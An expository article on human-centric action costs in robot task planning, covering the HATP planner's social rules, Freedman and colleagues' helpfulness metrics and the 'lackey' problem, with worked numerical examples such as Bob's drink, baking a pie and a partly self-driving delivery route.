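# Human preferences, biases and cognitive load in the cost functions of helpful robots

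## Plans, action costs and models of a human partner

A robot can usually help someone in several ways, such as fetching one thing or another, doing the whole job, or keeping out of the way. In automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action in advance, a program called a planner makes this choice. It assigns each action a number, called its *action cost*, and looks for the course of action with the lowest total. Action costs commonly measure steps, time or fuel. In *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, Freedman, Levine, Williams and colleagues (2020) proposed that a helpful robot should also take account of the person. A driver, for example, may like motorways and dislike residential streets. Such a *human-centric cost* reflects how a particular person experiences an action, as well as the resources it uses.

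### A drink on the sofa

In *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, Montreuil, Clodic and Alami tested their planner on a small household task that can introduce the vocabulary. Bob is on the sofa and wants a drink there, the bottle is on the table, the glass is in a closed cupboard, and a robot is at the door. The step counts and costs below are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

A description of where everything is at one moment is a *state*. An *action* turns one state into another, and it has preconditions: Bob can take the glass only if he is at the cupboard and the cupboard is open. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, in this case that Bob is on the sofa with the glass and the bottle. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state that meets the goal. For a plan π with actions a₁ to aₙ, *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action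 Costs* (2022) gives the standard definition of the *plan cost*:

cost(π) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

Here c(a) is the cost of action a. A plan is *optimal* if no other plan for the same problem costs less. If two plans tie for the lowest cost, the planner in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* (2024) picks one by a fixed rule. If no plan exists, Freedman and colleagues set the cost to infinity.

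The optimal plan depends on the cost assigned to each action. Suppose Bob is at the cupboard, and there is a dirty glass in the sink beside it. He can open the cupboard and take the clean glass, which is two actions, or wash the dirty one, which is one. If every action costs 1, washing is optimal, with a total cost of 1 rather than 2. If costs are measured in seconds, with 2 for opening, 2 for taking and 20 for washing, then using the clean glass is optimal, with a total of 4 rather than 20, although the room, the goal and the available actions are the same. If Bob has a bad shoulder and reaching into the cupboard therefore costs 30, washing is optimal again.

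*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) extends a standard language for writing down planning problems. Fox and Long point out that the same start and goal can have entirely different optimal plans under different measures, and that a plan with more actions can score better. *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) gives an example from air travel. When the planner minimised only fuel, it slowed the aircraft down. When it minimised fuel plus ten times the total time, it accepted refuelling stops to save time.

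With a robot in the room, the planner can produce a *joint plan*, which gives actions to both agents and lets them work at the same time. In *HATP*, a later account of the planner that Montreuil and colleagues built, Lallement, de Silva and Alami (2014) explain that the planner first finds one sequence of actions for the whole team. It then splits the sequence into a stream for each agent, with links wherever one agent has to wait for the other. When an agent has nothing to do for a step, its action is called a *no-op*. The time from the start of the plan to its end is the *makespan*.

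Leave the dirty glass aside and consider three joint plans for Bob's drink:

- Bob alone: Bob walks to the cupboard, opens it, takes the glass, walks to the table, takes the bottle and walks back to the sofa. The robot performs six no-ops.
- Shared: Bob walks to the cupboard, opens it, takes the glass and walks back. Meanwhile the robot drives to the table, takes the bottle, drives to the sofa and waits for one step. In the fifth step it hands Bob the bottle.
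- Robot serves: the robot drives to the cupboard, opens it, takes the glass, drives to the table, takes the bottle, drives to the sofa and hands over both. Bob performs six no-ops before the handover.

### Three choices in every cost function

The designer of a cost function has to decide whose actions add to the cost. The table shows the cost of each of the three plans under four rules, counting the handover as one action for each agent.

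| Charging rule | Bob alone | Shared | Robot serves | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step of makespan | 6 | 5 | 7 | Shared |
| 1 per action by either agent, no-ops free | 6 | 9 | 8 | Bob alone |
| 1 per action by Bob, no-ops free | 6 | 5 | 1 | Robot serves |
| 1 per action by Bob, no-ops also 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | Shared |

Planners traditionally add up all the actions in a plan, whoever performs them. This is an odd rule for a helpful robot because it gives the robot's work the same weight as the human's, so the total is lowest when the robot leaves the human to do the task alone. Freedman and colleagues note that the sum also does not reflect how the agents divide the work.

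Counting only Bob's costs has the opposite effect. The robot does everything, and Freedman and colleagues worry that a robot built to maximise its helpfulness (the saving in cost that it brings) would become a "lackey" and that its owner would have every reason to be lazy. They suggest giving no-ops a cost as a possible remedy. If a no-op costs n, the serving plan costs Bob 1 + 6n and the shared plan costs him 5, so the robot still does all the work until n exceeds two thirds of the cost of an ordinary action. It is also not obvious that idleness should have a cost, because, as they point out, waiting uses little energy but does use time. For someone with a broken leg, the serving plan may well be the right one.

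In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) add the costs of both agents, but observe that roboticists often set the robot's cost to zero because wear and battery charge are small next to the human effort a robot can save. The total then counts only the person's actions, which brings back the lackey problem.

The designer must also choose what action costs measure. Freedman and colleagues mention steps, makespan, effort and, for a delivery team with a partly self-driving vehicle, the miles that the human drives. For the human side, Patel and Chernova list physical effort, resources, preference and enjoyment, and say that boredom or fatigue can change the amounts. They also count the overhead of dealing with the robot and the disturbance when it gets in the way.

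Combining several of these quantities in one cost function requires someone to choose their relative weights, such as the ten-to-one weight on time in the air travel problem. The model must also record each quantity. In a vehicle example by Fox and Long, the planner can minimise fuel but cannot minimise distance, because no action in the model updates a distance counter. Similarly, a planner cannot take into account that Bob hates washing up unless the model records it.

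If an action that Bob enjoys, such as pouring drinks, has a negative cost, the plan's total cost falls each time he does it. Fox and Long show that when an action improves the score and nothing limits its use, there may be no optimal plan, because one more repetition is always better. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping every cost positive, so a pleasant chore has a low cost but never a negative one.

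The remaining choice is between a cost that the planner can trade off and a constraint that it may not break. Montreuil and colleagues chose the trade-off. Their planner adds a penalty for each broken "social rule" to the sum of the action costs:

score = sum of action costs + sum of penalties for broken rules

The rules for Bob's living room penalized leaving the cupboard open, putting the bottle on the sofa, and having the robot put an object down just for Bob to pick it up. Montreuil and colleagues first ran an established planner on the task with action costs but no penalties. In the best plan it found in 30 seconds, Bob did a small part of several jobs and finished none, he and the robot often waited for each other, and the robot left the bottle on the sofa. With the penalties included, their own planner searched all the possibilities in about 16.5 seconds and assigned the glass to Bob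 and nearly all the work with the bottle to the robot. The second plan looks more sensible, but this is one simulated scenario, and they report no test of whether people prefer such plans.

By 2014, according to Lallement and colleagues, the planner instead used such rules to filter out unsuitable plans, for example by limiting how long a person may spend waiting.

Treating a social rule as a cost or as a constraint can lead to different plans when breaking the rule would save a lot. *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) covers a robot that might cut through a queue. Its planner adds a social cost, multiplied by a weight w, to the ordinary cost of travel. Suppose going round the queue adds 4 metres and cutting through it has a social cost of 10. With w = 0.1 the robot cuts through, because that adds only 1 to the total. With w = 1 it goes round, but it would still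 cut through if the detour grew beyond 10 metres. A constraint, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty, would stop it from cutting through however long the detour. However, constraints can leave some jobs undone. In *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009) forbade a vacuum-cleaning robot to be in the same room as the resident, so it cannot clean the kitchen if the resident never leaves it.

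### Predicting a person and scoring an outcome

A joint plan includes actions for the person, but the robot can't make the person carry them out. According to *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (2017), the robot can use such a plan to anticipate what the person will do, suggest a course of action or ask for help. These uses require a model of the person that predicts what they will do and scores how good the outcome is for them. Patel and Chernova use separate symbols for prediction and scoring: a human policy, which gives the person's next action for a given state and goal, and a human action cost.

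A robot that predicts its human partner poorly wastes time even when its cost function is right. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online experiment in which 234 participants solved route puzzles with a simulated robot. One version of the robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its own part of it. Another replanned for both partners each time the person reached a target. Both versions aimed for a short total time, but teams finished significantly faster with the robot that replanned.

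Some facts about a person matter only for prediction, such as the resident's daily schedule in the study by Cirillo and colleagues. In a test in a real flat, their system narrowed six possible morning routines to two, and the planner prepared a different continuation for the robot depending on whether the resident had finished relaxing in the living room. The robot used the schedule to predict where the resident would be, but the schedule did not make any outcome better or worse for them. The cost in the plan was the robot's battery use.

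The same applies to a partner's false beliefs. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) have the robot track what its partner believes, anticipate when those beliefs will become false, and tell the partner if the error matters. If the robot moved the bottle off the table while Bob was out, it should expect him to look for it there and account for his failed search when it scores the plan.

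Short-sightedness is a subtler example, and an easier one to get wrong. In a handover task that Dragan describes, people took an object from a robot and put it down somewhere else. The robot assumed that they would choose whichever grip was most comfortable at the moment of the handover, even if it meant twisting an arm or changing grip at the end. Some invented discomfort costs for a mug that has to go on a shelf show what follows:

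| How the robot holds the mug | Person's grip | At the handover | At the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards the person | By the handle | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Handle towards the person | Around the body | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Handle away from the person | Around the body | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A robot that assumes people think ahead offers the handle because it expects a total of 4, but the person grabs the handle and the total is 10. If the robot predicts this short-sighted choice but scores only comfort at the handover, it still offers the handle, because that gives the lower score (1 instead of 2), and the total is again 10. The robot in Dragan's account predicts the short-sighted choice and scores the whole task, so it turns the handle away, which gives a total of 5 instead of 10.

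So the robot should account for the person's short-sightedness only when predicting what they will do. This assumes that the person minds the discomfort at the shelf but doesn't think of it in time. If they knew the ending would be awkward and still wanted the easy grip, that would be a preference, and the robot would be overriding it.

### Preference, bias, emotion and cognitive load

Freedman and colleagues list biases, emotions and preferences together as things that influence how people see an action, and they mention cognitive load a few lines later. These four factors play different roles in a cost function.

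A *preference* is what a person would rather have or do, given correct beliefs about the options. It changes that person's action costs relative to each other. Montreuil and colleagues give each agent its own cost for each action, so if Bob can wash up but dislikes it, his cost for washing up rises and the robot's stays the same. The lowest-cost plan then tends to assign the washing-up to the robot. Predictions of Bob's behaviour should usually account for the preference too, since he is likely to avoid washing up.

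A *bias* is a systematic error in belief or choice that leads a person away from what they prefer. Suppose Bob always thinks the trip to the cupboard takes 10 seconds when it takes 30. A robot can build this bias into its cost function by counting the trip as 10 seconds, or it can count the trip as 30 seconds and use the bias only to predict that Bob will set off as if it took 10.

An *emotion* is a passing state, such as fear or frustration, that changes how an action feels at the time. Representing it calls for a cost that depends on the state s as well as the action a, written c(s, a) instead of c(a). *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs* allows state-dependent costs in its definitions but adds that in practice the cost almost always depends on the action alone. Another difficulty is that the relevant part of the state is inside the person. In the model by Patel and Chernova,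 internal states such as fatigue are hidden from the robot.

*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task makes on a person's attention, memory and reasoning. A cost function that includes it counts mental work, such as keeping an eye on the robot or answering its questions, as well as physical actions. Some of the robot's own actions then have a cost for the person. Silently bringing the bottle may have no cost for Bob, but asking him which bottle he meant makes him stop what he was doing and think.

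## Helpfulness as a saving in cost

A planner that has action costs can also measure the robot's contribution. The paper in which Freedman and colleagues proposed human-centric costs is mainly about this measure, which they call *helpfulness*. It is the plan cost for the person acting alone minus the plan cost when the robot takes part. The idea goes back to *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2017), which introduced a metric for the benefits of an interaction.

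The running example in the 2020 paper is baking a blueberry pie. A person baking alone needs nine steps. With a robot, the job takes six because the two can work at the same time. For instance, the robot preheats the oven while the person fetches the butter. The cost is the number of steps until the pie is ready, so the robot's helpfulness is 9 − 6 = 3.

### The formulas

Written out, helpfulness is

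H = cost(person alone) − cost(team)

The team's plan may be a joint plan that both agents know, or it may emerge as the robot and the person respond to each other. If the robot doesn't know how the person would work alone, Freedman and colleagues assume that they would work optimally, which makes H a lower bound on the actual saving. For example, if a baker would really have taken eleven steps alone, a six-step team plan saves five steps, but H is only three because the optimal solo plan takes nine.

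Saving three steps means more in a nine-step job than in a ninety-step one. *Relative helpfulness*, which Freedman and colleagues credit to Levine (2019), therefore divides the saving by the cost of working alone:

H_R = (cost(person alone) − cost(team)) / cost(person alone)

For the pie this is 3/9, or one third. (The formal definition in the 2020 paper mistakenly repeats the person's symbol where the team's should be.) The size of a saving relative to the whole job matters most when someone is deciding whether to start. A person can move one piece of furniture across a room alone and treat any help as a bonus. Before loading a houseful of furniture onto a truck, they will want to know what share of the effort the robot will save, and they may wait until it is available or look for another helper.

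*Normalized helpfulness* compares the saving with the largest one that this person and this robot could have achieved together:

H_N = H / (cost(person alone) − cost(best team plan))

Suppose the robot works slowly and the pie takes seven steps instead of six. Helpfulness is 2, relative helpfulness is 2/9 and normalized helpfulness is 2/3. A robot that can help only a little, but helps as much as it can, has a low relative score and a normalized score of 1. If even the best team plan saves nothing, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that can't help bake because it has no arms, the normalized formula divides zero by zero.

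All this assumes that the robot knows what the person is making. Usually it has to guess, so Freedman and colleagues define *expected helpfulness*, which averages over the possible team plans π, weighted by their probability given the robot's observations O:

E[H_R | O] = Σ H_R(π) × Pr(π | O)

Suppose the person takes out blueberries, and the robot estimates a 70% chance of a pie and a 30% chance of a smoothie. If it starts on the pie and is right, its relative helpfulness is 1/3. If it is wrong, suppose it gets in the way and the smoothie takes six steps instead of five, which gives −1/5. The expected value is 0.7 × 1/3 − 0.3 × 1/5, or about 0.17, so starting on the pie is better on average than doing nothing, which scores 0. The robot revises the probabilities as the person takes out more ingredients.

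### Negative and infinite values

In ordinary cooperation, relative helpfulness lies between 0 and 1. If a person wants a pie, it is 1 when the robot already has a finished one to hand over, and 0 when the robot does nothing or boils water for spaghetti. Boiling water would help if the person wanted spaghetti, so the score depends on the task as well as the robot.

Helpfulness is negative when the team's plan costs more than working alone. This can happen by accident, as when a clumsy robot keeps dropping the flour and the pie plates. Helpfulness has no lower limit. A robot that turns a nine-step job into a 27-step one has a relative helpfulness of −2.

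Helpfulness can be infinite because an unreachable goal has an infinite cost. If a robot cuts the oven's power cord and there is no other way to bake, its helpfulness is minus infinity. Its helpfulness is plus infinity if a person burns every pie they bake alone and the robot never burns one.

Many people who need an assistive robot cannot do the task alone. For them, any robot that completes the task has a helpfulness of plus infinity, whether it takes six steps or sixty. Relative and normalized helpfulness don't distinguish such robots either, since each divides one infinite quantity by another. To choose between two of them, a designer would have to compare the costs of the team plans directly.

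### Tests in simulated kitchens

Because of the pandemic, Freedman and colleagues tested the measure with simulated people. Their test domain, *Foodworld*, is a version of Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which an agent picks up blocks and stacks them. In Foodworld the blocks are food and utensils, and a dish is a particular stack. A blueberry pie is a pan, butter, dough, blueberries and sugar, from the bottom up. Each agent can hold one item at a time and can take only the top item of a stack.

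The kitchen contained twelve items, with six possible dishes of three to five items each. Almost every item stood by itself in the organized version, while the cluttered version had six stacks of up to three items. Each time step cost 1, whatever the two agents did. The table gives the costs of the optimal plans, first for the person alone and then with the robot.

| Dish | Organized: alone, with robot | Relative helpfulness | Cluttered: alone, with robot | Relative helpfulness |
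|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar cookie | 6, 4 | 0.33 | 10, 6 | 0.40 |
| Blueberry pie | 10, 6 | 0.40 | 16, 8 | 0.50 |
| Fudge | 8, 5 | 0.38 | 12, 6 | 0.50 |
| Jelly donut | 6, 4 | 0.33 | 14, 8 | 0.43 |
| Chocolate-chip cookie | 6, 4 | 0.33 | 12, 6 | 0.50 |
| Cake | 12, 6 | 0.50 | 12, 6 | 0.50 |

For every dish except the cake, the robot saves a larger share of the steps in the cluttered kitchen, where it can lift things out of the way while the person works. No share exceeds a half, which is about what one would expect when two equally able agents divide a job. Normalized helpfulness is 1 in all twelve cases by construction, because the team plans are optimal. The formulas give sensible numbers here, but they measure how much a perfect helper could save on each task.

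In another simulation, the robot had to infer the goal. The simulated person began making a pie in the organized kitchen while the robot ran PReTCIL, a framework from Freedman's dissertation, *Integrating Recognition and Decision Making to Close the Interaction Loop* (2020), for observing a person, inferring their goal and planning the robot's actions in response. The robot waited for two steps, recognised that the person was making a pie and began to help, and they finished four steps later. The total of six steps matches the best joint plan, so normalized helpfulness rose from 0 to 1 and relative helpfulness from 0 to 0.4. Normalized helpfulness reached its maximum even though the robot idled for a third of the steps, because the cost counted elapsed steps regardless of who did the work.

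The largest experiment varied how much risk the robot would take. It used RIKER, a program from Levine's thesis that chooses a robot's actions while trying to keep the team's probability of failure below a limit Δ. The simulated person wanted oatmeal, cereal or waffles with equal probability, and the robot could either start at once or watch first. Freedman and colleagues ran 2,100 simulated breakfasts, 50 for each value of Δ. As the limit became stricter, expected helpfulness dropped near Δ = 0.5. A cautious robot often does nothing until it is sure, whereas a bold one saves more when it guesses right but fails more often, for example by starting on the wrong breakfast.

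The bold robot's advantage depends partly on how the simulation treated failure. The simulation ended each run when the team failed and counted helpfulness only up to that point, so it left out the cost of clearing away the wrong breakfast. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that letting the runs continue could lower the scores. If a failed breakfast had an infinite cost, as an unreachable goal does elsewhere in the paper, a single failure would make the average score minus infinity.

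Freedman and colleagues did not test human-centric costs. The Foodworld agents were simulated and had uniform action costs, and the breakfasts involved no real people either.

### The lackey argument

Freedman and colleagues also want robots to use helpfulness while they plan. If two unfinished plans look equally cheap, for instance, an assistive robot should first explore the one with the greater helpfulness. This raises the question of what a robot would do if it simply made its helpfulness as large as possible. Their worry about a "lackey" rests on four premises:

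1. Only the person's actions add to the plan cost.
2. Doing nothing costs the person nothing.
3. The robot can do the whole task without the person.
4. The robot chooses the plan with the greatest helpfulness.

The first three premises imply that there is a plan with a cost of 0, in which the robot works and the person waits. If no action has a negative cost, no plan can have a lower cost, so under the fourth premise the robot chooses a plan with a cost of 0. For the pie, helpfulness would be 9, and relative and normalized helpfulness would both be 1. Any plan in which the person does an action with a positive cost scores lower.

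The points so far follow from arithmetic, but the claim that such a robot makes its owner lazy is a prediction about people, and Freedman and colleagues offer no evidence for it. If it is true, the cost of the person acting alone may change over time. Whether the laziness would be bad depends on the task, and few people object to a washing machine doing all of their laundry.

Premise 2 has a worse consequence for human-centric costs, because a free no-op combined with positive action costs implies that people would rather do nothing than anything else. Suppose the person loves making dough. Making dough might cost only 0.1, but doing nothing costs 0, so the robot takes over the dough as well. Giving no-op a cost removes this implication. If making dough costs 0.1, idleness 0.5 and washing up 2, the planner can represent someone who prefers making dough to sitting idle, and sitting idle to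 washing up. This seems a better reason for giving no-op a cost than the fear of laziness.

As a cure for the lackey problem, a cost for no-op is less reliable. Freedman and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing has some cost, the robot is most helpful when the agents split the work and do it side by side. As with Bob's drink, that holds only if the cost is high enough. For a more general case, take a job of W identical actions that either agent can do in any order, one per step. Each of the person's actions costs 1 and each no-op costs n. If the person does k actions, and k is no more than half of the total, the robot needs W − k steps for the rest and the person is idle for W − 2k of them. The person's cost is

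k + n(W − 2k) = nW + (1 − 2n)k

When n is below one half, this rises with every action the person takes on, and the robot still does everything. When n is above one half, it falls until the two have equal shares. For a job of ten actions:

| Cost of a no-op | Robot does all ten | Five actions each | Most helpful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Robot does everything |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 | Robot does everything |
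| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | Equal shares |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Equal shares |

A small change in n that crosses a threshold switches the robot from doing the whole job to doing half, and no value of n makes it prefer, say, seven actions for itself and three for the person. The threshold also depends on the robot's speed. If the robot works twice as fast as the person, it does the whole job until n exceeds two thirds. At n = 1 the person's cost is the number of steps the job takes, so working and waiting count the same.

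Freedman and colleagues' doubt about whether idleness should have a cost seems justified, because what a person loses by waiting depends on what they can do in the meantime. Someone who has to stand by to take a hot tray from the robot loses that time, whereas someone who can go and read loses nothing. A planner with only one kind of no-op assigns the same cost to both kinds of waiting.

### Whether people would call it help

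Even with well-chosen costs, a saving may not be what people mean by help. Freedman and colleagues end with some cases in which a robot does roughly what it set out to do but the person is unimpressed. In one, the robot carries a bag of pretzels to the kitchen and leaves the heavy milk cartons and the cans to the person. The measure handles this case well. If the cost is the weight the person carries, the robot's helpfulness is barely above zero, and if the robot could have carried the milk, its normalized helpfulness is low too. A record of only whether the robot "helped with the groceries" would not show how little it helped.

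In another case, a person is vacuuming a carpet. The robot walks round the edge to keep out of the way but trips over the cord and unplugs the vacuum, so the person has to stop and plug it back in. Helpfulness is negative, which fairly describes the effect. But it would be just as negative if the robot had pulled the plug on purpose, and most people would see those two robots differently. Freedman and colleagues introduce helping as something an agent does "with honest intentions", yet their formula has no term for intentions.

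Psychological evidence suggests that people take both intention and effect into account. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, showed people animations in which a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out, while a blue agent moves boxes to help or hinder it. Separate groups of 50 judged what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, and how responsible blue was for the outcome. In the first experiment, the responsibility ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a model that used only the judgments of whether red would have succeeded without blue, 0.90 with one that used only the judgments of intention, and 0.93 with one that used both. In a second experiment, where blue could pretend to help, the correlations were 0.86, 0.83 and 0.92 respectively.

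People therefore judge partly by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the helper, which is the comparison used to define helpfulness. This comparison predicts their judgments better when combined with intention. The experiments are only indirect evidence about robots, because the agents were animated shapes, participants rated responsibility rather than helpfulness, and the comparison covered only success or failure, not the number of steps saved.

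Some informal evidence also comes from people who used a robot's planning software. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) describes a conference demonstration in which about fifteen attendees played a turn-based block-stacking game with a PReTCIL agent or watched others play. Users found the agent's help less useful when it watched for too long before joining in. In the Foodworld run, by contrast, a two-step wait left normalized helpfulness at 1. The delays may not be comparable, but a wait that adds nothing to the makespan can still matter to the person working during it.

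Some games failed outright because the agent could find no plan and performed no-ops (did nothing) while holding a block that the user needed. Under the paper's definitions, the agent's helpfulness in these games was minus infinity. In a talk announced in the University of Aberdeen's *Towards Closed-Loop Interactive Autonomous Systems*, a speaker who had presented PReTCIL at a dissertation defence said that it worked mathematically and in computational tests, but "things went wrong when people interacted with an implementation".

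Freedman and colleagues left it to future work to repeat their experiments with real people and to compare helpfulness with people's own ratings of a robot. In *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI*, Freedman (2022) later cited evidence that people mostly think qualitatively, asked whether some middle ground could correlate objective and subjective evaluations, and urged AI researchers to test with people throughout development instead of waiting for a finished system. He did not report such a comparison, and there doesn't appear to be a published one, so we don't yet know whether people would find a robot with a relative helpfulness of 0.4 any more helpful than one with 0.3.

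## Scaling action costs to what a person likes and dislikes

To illustrate a human-centric cost, Freedman and colleagues imagine someone who delivers packages in a partly self-driving vehicle. This driver likes motorways and dislikes residential streets, so they suggest scaling the action costs until

c(motorway) < c(no-op) < c(residential)

The first inequality means that the driver would rather drive on a motorway than do nothing, and the second means that they would rather do nothing than drive through a residential area. The planner needs the position of doing nothing (no-op) in the order. Someone who loves all driving and someone who hates all driving may both prefer motorways to residential streets, but the vehicle should let the first person drive and take over from the second.

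### Dividing the drive

Freedman and colleagues give no numbers, so this example assumes that driving a motorway segment costs the driver 1, a no-op costs 2 and driving a residential segment costs 4. The route has six motorway segments and three residential ones, and each takes one step. Only the driver's actions add to the total cost, and the driver performs a no-op whenever the vehicle drives. Handing over the wheel adds no cost here, although in practice it would take some attention.

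| Who drives | Six motorway segments | Three residential segments | Plan cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver drives everything | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Vehicle drives everything | 12 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Vehicle drives the residential part | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Vehicle drives the motorway part | 12 | 12 | 24 | −6 |

A vehicle that drives the whole way does not help this driver, because the boredom on the motorway cancels the relief in the residential streets. If cost were measured by the miles the human drives, the same plan would have a relative helpfulness of 1, the highest possible score. Freedman and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people may see a robot as more helpful when it acts in ways that satisfy them, even if it saves fewer resources.

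The best division follows from a short calculation. Let T be the set of segments that the vehicle takes over and n the cost of a no-op. On each segment a in T, the driver's cost changes from c(a) to n, so

H = Σ (c(a) − n), summed over the segments in T

Each residential segment adds 4 − 2 = 2 to helpfulness, and each motorway segment adds 1 − 2 = −1. The sum is largest when T includes every segment with c(a) above n and none with c(a) below it. The robot should therefore take over exactly the actions that cost the person more than a no-op. If an action costs the same as a no-op, helpfulness is the same whoever does it.

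This rule assumes that each action the robot takes over makes the person wait for one step. That holds on the road if the vehicle drives as fast as the person would. If it drives through residential streets at half speed, the driver waits through two no-ops per segment, at a cost of 4, and gains nothing. In a kitchen, the robot can often work while the person does something else. Taking over an action is then worthwhile even if the person finds it only slightly costly, because nobody has to wait. The planner should therefore compare the cost of the action with the cost of the waiting that the takeover causes.

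### Why the order is not enough

For this one route, the order of the three costs determines who should drive where, so any other numbers in the same order would give the same division of the driving. This order is *ordinal* information, which ranks the options without showing how far apart they are. *Cardinal* information also includes the size of the differences between them, and a planner needs it to choose between routes.

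Suppose the self-driving system is off and the driver can take either eight motorway segments or three residential ones. The motorway route costs 8. If each residential segment costs 4, the residential route costs 12 and the planner chooses the motorway. If each costs 2.5, the residential route costs 7.5 and the planner chooses that instead. Both values fit the order, since both are above the no-op's cost of 2. The two routes cost the same when a residential segment costs 8/3, or about 2.67, so the planner needs a figure for how many motorway segments the driver would accept to avoid one residential segment.

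The problem remains when the self-driving system is turned back on. The vehicle can drive the residential route while the driver sits through three no-ops. At 2 each, the no-ops cost 6 in total, which is less than the motorway route, but at 3 each they cost 9, which isn't. Both values again fit the order. A robot might estimate such numbers from the routes a person has driven, but it can't get them from the person's statement that they prefer motorways.

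Relative helpfulness also depends on where the cost scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every cost in the original example makes a motorway segment cost 2, a no-op 3 and a residential segment 5. The driver's total cost is then 27 when driving alone and 21 when the vehicle drives the residential part. Helpfulness is still 6, because both plans have nine steps and so both totals rise by 9. But relative helpfulness drops from 6/18, or 0.33, to 6/27, or 0.22. Subtracting 2 from each of the original costs would make the total for the solo drive 0, and calculating relative helpfulness would then require dividing by zero.

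Shifting the zero point of the costs can also change which plan is optimal when plans differ in length. With residential segments at 4, the motorway route costs 8 in total and the residential route 12, so the motorway route is optimal. Adding 1 to every cost raises the totals to 16 for the motorway route and 15 for the residential route, which makes the residential route optimal. Doubling every cost, by contrast, changes neither the choice of plan nor relative helpfulness.

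An action should have a cost of zero if the person doesn't care whether the plan includes it, because a step that is left out adds nothing to the plan's cost. A motorway cost of 1 means that the driver would still prefer a shorter trip, however much they like motorways. For someone who takes the long way round for pleasure, the cost is negative, which brings the risk of endless repetition that Fox and Long described. A relative helpfulness of 0.33 for one driver and 0.22 for another is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer fixed zero in the same way for both.

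### HATP and its social rules

HATP, the Human Aware Task Planner, was an early planner that took likes and dislikes into account. Montreuil and colleagues tested it in 2007 on a task involving Bob's drink. Each agent's cost for an action combines the action's usefulness and difficulty, and can depend on the context.

HATP adds up the costs of both agents, and its scoring formula has no separate term for idleness. It could still give the four delivery plans the same costs (18, 18, 12 and 24) if each segment that the vehicle drives had a cost of 2. But the 2 would then represent the vehicle's running costs instead of the driver's boredom, so a change in those running costs could change who drives on the motorway.

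Montreuil and colleagues argue that suitable action costs are not enough to make a plan socially acceptable. Two actions that are each easy can still be annoying in combination, which is why HATP also has its penalties for broken social rules. The penalties can depend on the context too, and there are six kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | What HATP penalises |
|---|---|
| Undesirable state | A situation such as the robot holding food and a cleaning product at the same time |
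| Undesirable sequence | An unpleasant combination of actions, such as the robot putting an object down just before the person picks it up |
| Bad decomposition | A way of doing a task that should be a last resort, such as leaving an object inside a piece of furniture instead of on top |
| Effort balancing | A plan in which one agent does far more than the other |
| Control of intricacy | Too many points at which the agents must synchronise, which makes the plan fragile and can make the person feel trapped |
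| Abstraction legibility | A plan whose outline is too complicated to present to the person for approval |

A penalty on the whole plan can produce results that a fixed cost for no-ops cannot. In the earlier ten-action job, no value of the no-op cost made the robot prefer seven actions for itself and three for the person. Suppose instead that the person's actions cost 1 each, no-ops are free, and the penalty is one sixteenth of the square of the difference between the two workloads. The seven–three split then scores 3 + 16/16 = 4. If the person does two actions or four, the score is 4.25, and an equal split scores 5. (Montreuil and colleagues don't give a formula for effort balancing, so this one is only an illustration.)

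HATP also uses the score to guide its search. It is a *hierarchical* planner, which means it breaks a large task into smaller ones until only actions remain. As it searches, it keeps track of the best complete plan so far and abandons any unfinished plan that already scores worse. This is safe because all costs and penalties are positive, so adding actions to a plan cannot improve its score.

The established planner in the test with Bob's drink was SHOP2, another hierarchical planner. It lacked only the penalties, so the comparison is evidence about social rules more than about costs that reflect likes and dislikes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of social rules, because SHOP2's unfinished search may have caused some of the confusion in its plan. Montreuil and colleagues were still developing the evaluation of social rules, and HATP did not yet run on a robot.

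They do not explain how to set the size of a penalty. As with the driver, a designer who knows that Bob dislikes bottles on the sofa still doesn't know what number to choose.

### Later planners from the same laboratory

HATP came from LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, where work on it has continued. In *A Task Planner for an Autonomous Social Robot* (2009), Alili, Alami and Montreuil reported a trial with a real robot and a human partner. By 2014 a designer could attach to each action a small program that calculated its cost. Lallement and colleagues point out that the planner finds the lowest-cost plan only among those its library of methods allows. If the library contains no method in which the vehicle drives in residential streets, the driver will have to drive there, however high the cost.

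These versions assumed that the person would do their part. *HATP/EHDA* (2022), by Buisan, Favier, Mayima and Alami, treats the robot as controllable and the person as uncontrollable. Its plan is a tree that branches wherever the person has a choice. It also distinguishes two kinds of inaction. Favier and colleagues explain that an agent's action is IDLE when it has no tasks left and WAIT when it has tasks but cannot do any of them yet. A planner that gave the two separate costs could distinguish a person who is free to go and read from one who has to stand by.

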